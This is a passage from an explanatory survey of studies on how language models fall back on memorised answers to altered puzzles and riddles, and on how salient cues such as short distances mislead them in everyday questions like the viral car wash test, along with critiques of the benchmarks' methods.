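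Some of the altered stories are less clear than they should be. In the story where Sam can't read, she has no way of knowing what is in the bag, so there is no definite right answer. The story with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The last story has the same statement about both men, although Mark moved the cat himself.

Small details could change GPT-3.5's answer. Ullman also tested the transparent bag by telling the model that Sam is delighted with her find and having it complete "She loves eating". GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space before one sentence.

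Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models go wrong. They used 14 stories in which a character reads a false label on a transparent container, and collected 20 answers to each from GPT-4. The model had to choose between the contents and the label, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time. Calling the container "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character then looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%.

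The longer text doesn't explain most of that gain. Accuracy was 27% when the character instead recognised what the label said, and 56% when she only visualised what was inside. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. They think the models do more than match patterns but still lack a robust, human-like theory of mind. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also cites later evidence that spelling out what follows from the situation removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

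This makes the old answer weaker evidence of memory here than in the locker puzzle. A model that fails to infer that Anna can see the ice cream through the transparent container has only the label to use, and could conclude that she expects jam even if the original story was not in its training data. But the sentence that helped most nearly gives the answer away, so it might also have overridden a memorised answer. The experiment shows what information GPT-4 needed, but not whether it had memorised the old answer, because both explanations predict that this information would help.

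Ullman later applied the same idea to pictures, in a study that Fascendini and colleagues describe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman kept the arrangement but drew the lines at different lengths, then showed the picture to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models reported an illusion although there was none. He called this the illusion-illusion. A natural explanation is that the models relied on memory of the famous picture, though a model that can't measure the lines accurately may have little other information to use.

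### Puzzles made trivial

For their main experiment, Malek and colleagues took 97 logic puzzles that are common on the internet and edited each one slightly to make its answer obvious. Four people marked the answers of ten models by hand. Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost the most, falling from 79.4% to 17.5%, and OpenAI's o3 lost the least, falling from 87.6% to 74.2%. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives smaller gaps, from 9.1 to 54 points, without explaining the difference.)

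The researchers then moved 64 of the altered puzzles into an unfamiliar setting to check whether the models could handle the easy logic at all. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour unless the numbers are changed. With 15 purple chameleons, for example, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and both turn maroon. In the unfamiliar setting, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans change allegiance by the same rule.

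The table shows the percentage of right answers for the eight models that took every part.

| Model | 97 originals | 97 altered puzzles | 64 altered puzzles | The same 64 in an unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
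| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |

Every model did better in the unfamiliar setting, even though unfamiliar wording usually makes a question harder. Malek and colleagues conclude that the models failed at least partly because they had memorised the originals.

However, the way the researchers chose the puzzles exaggerates the effect. The writers had instructions to check that large models still got an altered puzzle wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. A model then rewrote the puzzle in an unfamiliar setting, and the researchers kept the new version only if the same model could solve it. Altered puzzles that were confusing for reasons unrelated to memory were therefore more likely to stay in the set, as were rewritten ones that happened to be especially clear. This would produce a gap between the two scores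 even if memory played no part. For o3, the gap was only 5 points, or three questions.

Memorised answers also can't explain all the failures. In the unfamiliar setting, where no famous answer could mislead them, o3 still missed 20% of the questions and GPT-4o missed 48%. Either these models had trouble with simple logic, or some of the questions were less obvious than intended.

The written solutions are better evidence because they show directly whether a model used material from the original puzzle. Malek and colleagues looked for assumptions or steps from the original that did not apply to the altered version, and found them in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 31 of GPT-4o's solutions and 22 of o1's, the model reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

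One of o1's errors was on a question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, since it includes the second. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. The second is now certain, but o1 chose the bank teller and explained the conjunction fallacy.

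A model can also reach a right answer by working from the original solution. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the original's argument about remainders after division by 3, found that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and answered yes. It didn't notice that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up. Reusing a familiar method can produce a new wrong answer too. When all the socks were green, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, whereas the original answer is 4. It considered the worst case, as in the original solution, and supposed that the first ten socks might come from ten different pairs. A tester who counted only exact repeats of the old answer would miss both cases.

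### Phantom recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean confidently giving a memorised solution that no longer fits. They made 149 variations of 25 familiar puzzles and tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on them. Three people marked the answers. The researchers also paired a thinking model from each company with a non-thinking one and counted the puzzles that only one of the two solved.

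| Thinking model | Accuracy | Non-thinking model | Accuracy | Only the thinking model solved | Only the non-thinking model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

The thinking models did better, but each pair is two different models, so extended reasoning may not be the only cause. It also didn't help on every puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 puzzles that Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong.

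In one variation, a condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires in fireplaces, a room with trained shooters, and a room with lions that haven't eaten in 3 days. Models from all three companies chose the lions, on the grounds that the animals would be dead or too weak to hurt him. Three days without food wouldn't kill a lion. The models seem to have reused the explanation from the original puzzle, where the lions go unfed for much longer, and changed only the number.

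Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also split each step in models' reasoning into a premise and a conclusion, and classified the steps. In a sound step, both are right. In a deductive failure, the premise is right but the conclusion is wrong, and in a compounded failure both are wrong. In fortuitous correctness, a wrong premise happens to lead to a right conclusion. They classed steps that only repeat a clue or an earlier finding as declarative statements. In five open-weight models, about half of the steps were sound, and deductive and compounded failures together made up about 25% to 35%.

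They then had another model, GPT-4o, classify the wrong premises. Its labels matched those of human markers only 71% of the time. The most common fault, at 24% to 27%, was insufficient evidence, where a premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion. Unsupported assumptions made up 21% to 23%, and distorted clues 18% to 22%. The rest were wrongly derived assumptions and errors carried over from earlier steps.

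These classes show where the reasoning broke down, but not whether a step came from the original puzzle. An answer that assumes the lions are dead could be classed as an "unsupported assumption" whether the model was repeating the original riddle or lacked information about lions. The classification therefore doesn't measure how common phantom recall is.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. The paper claims that the models were almost perfect on the original puzzles and that people did better on the altered ones, but it gives no scores for either. Some of the variations also need a new trick. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without a bridge and without getting its fur wet, and the accepted explanation is that the dog is bald. In the variation with the lions, the man has to notice that the fire is in a fireplace. The main advantage of an altered puzzle is that the right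 answer should be obvious, but a good solver could miss these answers too. Fascendini and colleagues' empty room is a much cleaner test.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues tested people as well as models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the altered version has a plain, literal answer. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. In another, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining, but they have three umbrellas.

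Nine models answered every riddle ten times, each time in a separate conversation. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the replies, and a person who checked 240 of the replies agreed closely with its marks. The researchers also asked 100 adults to answer six riddles each on paper, three original and three altered, with no time limit.

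In a separate memory test, each model received the first 40% of an original riddle's words and had to continue it word for word. The table includes the share of riddles each model reproduced almost exactly.

| | Originals answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly | Originals reproduced almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
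| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The people did better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while every model did worse. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick when the literal reading was enough. The people gave non-literal answers to 63.3% of the originals but only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models.

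A model might have learned that riddles usually have tricks and make one up for a riddle it has never seen, so an invented trick isn't necessarily a memorised one. The memory test helps to distinguish the two. Models that reproduced more riddles also answered more of the originals correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation alone is weak evidence of answering from memory, because a more capable model may be better at both remembering and solving.

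Comparing each riddle with its altered version is more informative. Fascendini and colleagues found that when a model's reproduction of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original text, its odds of answering the original correctly were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise get an altered riddle right half the time would then be right 43% of the time. We would expect this pattern if the model remembered the old answer, since greater ability should improve both results.

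The effect is modest, and its uncertainty is probably larger than the paper reports. The analysis accounts for differences between models and between riddles, but otherwise treats a model's ten answers to the same riddle as independent, although they will often be the same.

A model can also memorise a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered ones right and Claude only 34.6%. Gemini must have taken the changed details into account more often.

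Extended reasoning could explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, if the model reasons before answering by default. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model used thinking mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. Their study can't show how much thinking mode would help models other than Gemini. Malek and colleagues found that thinking models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also did worse on altered puzzles, which suggests that thinking mode wouldn't remove the problem entirely, though those models are older.

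Some of the riddles have more than one defensible answer. The cowboy who arrives and leaves on Sunday may have arrived just after midnight, stayed until morning and left the same day. In the altered version, he may have a horse called Sunday and still leave on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but accepted these alternatives in their main results. Models did much worse on the altered riddles under both scoring rules. The researchers classified five of the 30 originals as having a literal answer, so those pairs don't test whether a model can stop looking for a trick.

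The comparison with people has a weakness too. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. This makes sense for measuring how well people solve riddles, but the remaining participants had little memory of the originals to mislead them. Somebody who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also bring up the horse. To find out whether people resist a memorised answer better than models do, testers would need people who know the originals well.

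### Typing errors and expected tricks

A model that gives the old answer may have treated the change as a mistake. In an example from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the original puzzle has three ants at the corners of a triangle, each choosing a direction at random, and the probability that at least two collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none can collide. One model's response explicitly interpreted this as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the answer 3/4. The phrase is so odd that a person might well have done the same.

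Treating the change as a typing error and giving the old answer makes sense only if such errors are more common than deliberate changes. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who type something like the chameleon puzzle, 999 want the original and one wants the altered version. If 1 in 200 of the 999 accidentally types 15 instead of 13, there will be about five typing errors for every deliberate change, and the old answer is the better guess. But if only 1 in 20,000 makes that mistake, a deliberate change is about 20 times as likely as an error.

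The objection is therefore reasonable for a puzzle that differs from the original by one digit. It's much less convincing for the three girls with three umbrellas on a rainy walk, since nobody trying to type the original would write that by accident. A tester can meet the objection by changing several words so that the new meaning is unmistakable.

A model's response should also point out any suspected mistake in the question, as the response about the ants did, because the user may have meant the question literally. Fascendini and colleagues asked for a single answer and one sentence of explanation, which left little space for this. In Malek and colleagues' study, o1 had plenty of space, and its response mentioned the "classic form" of the Linda question but didn't state that it was replacing the user's question with that one.

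Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, not to use memorised solutions, and not to assume a standard interpretation. This should have helped a lot if models mostly failed because they were correcting what they took to be mistakes in the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points in the five open-weight models, but the best of them got only 56.4% right. However, these models were small, and they may have failed to follow the instructions or failed the puzzles for other reasons.

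Another objection is that answering as if there were a trick may be reasonable. Nearly every question on the internet that sounds like a riddle is one, and people don't normally ask how it's possible for a cowboy to arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because in either case the model hasn't checked whether the question needs a trick.

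Their reply seems right about the answer. The form of a question is a good reason to look for a trick, but not to invent one once the plain reading has answered the question. The people saw the same wording and usually didn't invent one. But they had some help, because half of each person's six riddles had no trick and anyone who noticed this early could adjust, while the models were given each riddle in a new conversation. A fairer comparison would give each person only one riddle, or give the models six in one conversation.

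### New games mistaken for old ones

A model can also apply a familiar solution when there is no specific original to remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation. People designed each game by hand to be new, and players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules by trying things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 recordings of the two models playing these games, along with the reasoning they wrote as they played. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

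The models repeatedly mistook the new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Breakout. One game depends on key combinations, but GPT-5.5 tentatively identified it as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball." The model based a theory of the whole game on a slight resemblance, then wasted its moves on actions that would make sense only in the familiar game.

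Models sometimes won a level despite misreading the game. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The game is about pushing objects and matching shapes, which the second level required. Claude kept clicking on the targets there and never recovered. A tester who saw only the first level would have thought that it understood the rules.

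ARC Prize found two other common problems. It considers the most frequent problem to be one of these, identifying what an action does without working out the rule behind it. ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the 160 games a false comparison spoiled. AI programs analysed the recordings first, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run with a different set-up, because the model didn't return its reasoning in the official test.

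Part of the confusion may have come from the test itself. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company points out that the official set-up threw away a model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each time. With its reasoning kept and older material summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. (The score measures how efficiently a player completes the levels compared with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of levels won.)

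OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, and it tested a newer model than the one ARC Prize had analysed. But its explanation fits some of what ARC Prize saw. GPT-5.5 kept switching from one familiar game to another, even after it had identified the right rule, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move might well do that.

Scores on the official test also rose quickly after the spring. In late July, OpenAI reported an official score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 18 times GPT-5.5's 0.43%.

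## Everyday questions in which an obvious cue misleads

A conspicuous detail can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the question is not a variation of a famous puzzle. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the best-known example to a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. Its author wanted to wash his car, and the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether he should walk or drive, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

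The chatbots probably gave an associated answer, since advice about short trips usually recommends walking. They are unlikely to have repeated a memorised answer, because no popular riddle asks this question and has "walk" as its answer.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to many more models. He works for Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many models. Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first run, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never. The five included Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4, as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

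Nearly all the explanations for walking cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on the first run, but its reasoning had nothing to do with the car wash. It argued that walking burns calories, that food production causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

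Some people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question. Of these, 71.5% said "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven of the 53 models did better than the people surveyed.

This figure comes from the company's own account, which doesn't describe how carefully people read the question. Careless clicking probably can't explain all the wrong answers, because 57% of participants would have had to pick a button at random while everyone else chose "drive". The figure is also only loosely comparable with GPT-5's result. GPT-5 changed its answer from one run to the next, whereas 71.5% of people choosing "drive" could mean that most would always say "drive" and the rest would always say "walk".

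The same difficulty arises with errands other than car washes. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions of 20 types. One type covers errands that require taking an object along, such as returning a rental car to an agency across the street or getting a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The models averaged 40% on these questions, and GPT-4o got none right. However, each type has only five questions, and Tang has no formal human results for comparison.

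### How the answer changes with distance

If a model recommends walking because the distance is short, its preference for walking should weaken as the distance grows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this in seven open-weight models by asking the car wash question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances, because buying coffee doesn't require having the car there.

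The researchers started the answer with "Final:" and calculated the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word, rather than having the models write a reply. From these they calculated the log-odds of walking, which are positive when "walk" is more likely than "drive".

Li and colleagues compared the results with two possibilities. If the need for the car settles the matter, the model should prefer driving at every distance, and its curve for the car wash should be flat and below zero. If the need for the car is only one influence among others, the curve should fall with distance just as it does for coffee, but lie lower:

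log-odds for the car wash ≈ log-odds for coffee + shift,

where the shift is a negative number.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m away | Car wash, 10 m away | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it would drive for coffee | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
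| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The two curves had similar shapes in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B's odds in favour of walking were e^6.1 (about 450 to 1) for coffee and e^2.4 (about 11 to 1) for the car wash. The need for the car cut the odds by a factor of about 40, but the model still gave walking a probability of 92%. This resembles the earlier account of competing answers, in which a changed detail has an effect too small to change the reply.

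GPT-OSS-120B preferred to drive at every distance, but the need for the car shifted its log-odds by about as much as Qwen3.5-27B's, 2.5 on average compared with 2.4. It reached the right answer because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. Someone who saw only its answer to the viral question would think the need for the car affected its answer far more than Qwen3.5-27B's.

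The conclusion that the need for the car merely shifts the curve is somewhat too simple, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, and the shift isn't always constant. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres, almost twice its average, so the need for the car had more influence at the distance that most favoured walking. A flat curve is also a strict standard, because a long trip gives people a second reason to drive. A person who understands that the car has to be there might still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 50 metres.

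These results describe an immediate preference, because the models had no chance to reason before answering. That chance can make a large difference. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B also had to give its reasoning, and it said "drive" in only one of ten runs.

Two other errands, filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, gave similarly shaped curves. The tyre shop is a poor test, though, because Li and colleagues count driving as the right answer but elsewhere in the paper use driving on a flat tyre as an example of something that isn't feasible.

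Models can also give a requirement more weight than a cue. Asked whether to carry a large purchase home, four of six models answered correctly at every distance from 50 metres to 50 kilometres. Five of the six never chose a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, however low its price.

### Which requirements models miss

Li and colleagues wrote the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how widespread such errors are. In each scenario, a cue such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method favours one action, but an unstated requirement rules it out. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times in their own words, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, marked all the answers. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the 142 basic scenarios in which the requirement applies.

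| Unstated requirement | Example of what goes wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The object has to be there | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method has to be capable of the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The business has to offer the service | Going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 83.9% |
| The steps and times have to be right | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% |

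Overall accuracy was 84.2%, so the models usually took an unstated requirement into account. The car wash type was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of these questions right and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. One reason may be that a person can walk to a car wash, even though that won't get the car washed, whereas carrying a sofa is obviously difficult.

Models also did worse when the cue was stronger. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, such as a car wash that is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, as we would expect if the cue favours one answer and the requirement another.

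HOB also includes scenarios rewritten so that the requirement no longer applies. In one, the user needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. Accuracy was lower on these for 11 of the 14 models and averaged 73.9%. This suggests that some models tend to recommend the more cautious action whether or not anything requires it. However, the rewritten prompts differ in length from the basic ones by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording could have contributed.

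### Right answers from a model that always drives

A model that answers "drive" to every question about walking or driving would get the viral car wash question right every time, and so would a model that takes into account that the car has to be there. As with the original cowboy riddle, a tester can't distinguish the two models by a right answer alone. If the tester instead asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash for a gift card, the first model would still answer "drive", while the second would answer "walk".

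Li and colleagues therefore built a further test, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs, each made up of two questions that differ in one small detail that changes the right answer. In one pair, the only difference is whether the question says *couch* or *lamp*, which matters because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. On average, the two questions in a pair differ in length by a quarter of a word.

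The scoring uses two probabilities. pA is the probability that the model chooses the action the requirement calls for, such as driving, when the requirement applies. pR is the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR.

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always answers "walk" or chooses at random also scores 0. Only a model that answers "drive" when driving is necessary and "walk" when it isn't scores 1.

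The balanced score puts the same information on the familiar scale of accuracy. It is the average of the accuracy on the two versions:

balanced score = ½ × (pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S) ÷ 2.

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the required action when the requirement applied, so its pA was 1.00. When the requirement was gone, it still chose that action 18% of the time. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.91. The model that always drives gets a balanced score of 0.5.

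| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
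| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

A test that uses only questions where the requirement applies reports pA. It overstates the balanced score by

pA − balanced score = ½ × (pR − (1 − pA)),

which is half the difference between the two error rates. GPT-5.4 applied an absent requirement 30.6% of the time and missed a real one 8.4% of the time, so its pA is too high by (0.306 − 0.084) ÷ 2, or 0.11. All ten models erred more often by applying a requirement that wasn't there, so pA made all of them look better than they were. It also changed their order. Claude Opus 4.6 is first by pA but fourth by balanced score.

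Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, who scored 0.867. That score is biased upward because the same ratings decided which scenarios stayed in the test. Five people judged each version, and a scenario stayed only if at least four of them agreed on the action for each version. This rule guaranteed the raters a pA of at least 0.8 and a pR of at most 0.2, so their selectivity had to be at least 0.6. People who had no part in choosing the scenarios would probably score lower.

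The top four models also score close enough to the raters that the difference could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's selectivity runs from 0.74 to 0.89. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout differ from the raters by too much for chance to explain.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Jo also used the car wash question to test whether better instructions help. Jo had built an interview-coaching program that once answered "drive", and wanted to know which part of its instructions led to that answer. These included STAR, a method job applicants use to structure their answers by situation, task, action and result. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, this time with the car wash 100 metres away.

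| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The same, with facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 |
| Expert adviser, using STAR | 17 |
| Expert adviser, using STAR, with the facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

The "task" step seems to have been the useful part. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The model also had the necessary knowledge when it failed. After a wrong answer with no instructions, it almost always corrected itself when asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, though that question more or less reveals the answer.

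Less than two weeks later, Jo (2026) reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that this success didn't carry over to the real program. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short STAR instructions worked 100 times out of 100. When the same method was part of the program's full instructions of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo also withdrew the suggestion that the first study had validated the program's design, and could not reproduce the original "drive" answer.

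Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. One response fits this explanation well: it began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, reached the requirement that the car be there and ended by recommending driving. But no experiment changed only the order of answer and reasoning, so the length of the instructions or the interview setting could also be responsible. The second study also has no run without instructions, so it can't show how much of the perfect score on Sonnet 4.6 was due to STAR.

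Both studies share a more basic weakness. They used only a question whose answer is "drive", so instructions that made the model always recommend driving would have scored just as well. To check for this, Li and colleagues tested three other prompts on their minimal pairs. These asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary to reach the goal, or to list the steps or resources the goal requires. Across four models, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps.

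Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's pA almost unchanged and raised its pR by 0.05, so its selectivity fell. On HOB, however, the same prompt raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it did much better when the requirement had been removed. When the requirement applied, where the prompt was supposed to help, its share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

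A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. Under this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action far more often when nothing required it, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test that used only questions with a real requirement would have shown almost no change.

These prompts may have had too little chance to work on the minimal pairs, however, because models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply, before any conditions they listed there. Jo blames the same order for the failures in the full program. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it starts its reply, had both the only significant gain and the largest loss. The prompts didn't help in this format, but a prompt that made a model reason first might do better. STAR itself still needs to be tested on pairs.

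### Questions full of numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies questions in which an impossible plan comes with many distracting details, rather than a single cue such as a short distance. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per load and a charge for every trip. The user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost, but the plan is impossible because the sand would run straight out of the funnel. In another, someone plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam they have already taken.

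The set, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 such questions. An answer counts as avoiding the trap only if it points out the problem early and doesn't then carry out the request. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

Those figures combine cases where a model missed the problem with cases where it noticed the problem but did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 avoided only 27.1% of the traps, but only 28.6% of its answers failed to mention the problem, compared with 31.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, the top model. When GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem, it usually still did the calculation. An answer that warned about the funnel and added that 300 kilograms would take 38 loads in a suitable container might be quite helpful to the user, but the marking scheme could well count it as a failure. The share of answers that never mention the problem is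 a better measure of how often a cue leads a model to miss it.

Models fell for the trap more often in questions with more numbers. This held within each of the four types of trap, which supports the idea that the numbers draw attention away from the impossible premise. But Wu and colleagues compared different questions instead of adding numbers to the same question, so the questions with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

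The researchers argue that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. To test this, they took answers in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked the models about the impossible premise on its own. The models recognised it as impossible in at least 90% of cases. This is less surprising given that the chosen answers had already mentioned the problem, and it doesn't show what the models knew when they never mentioned it.

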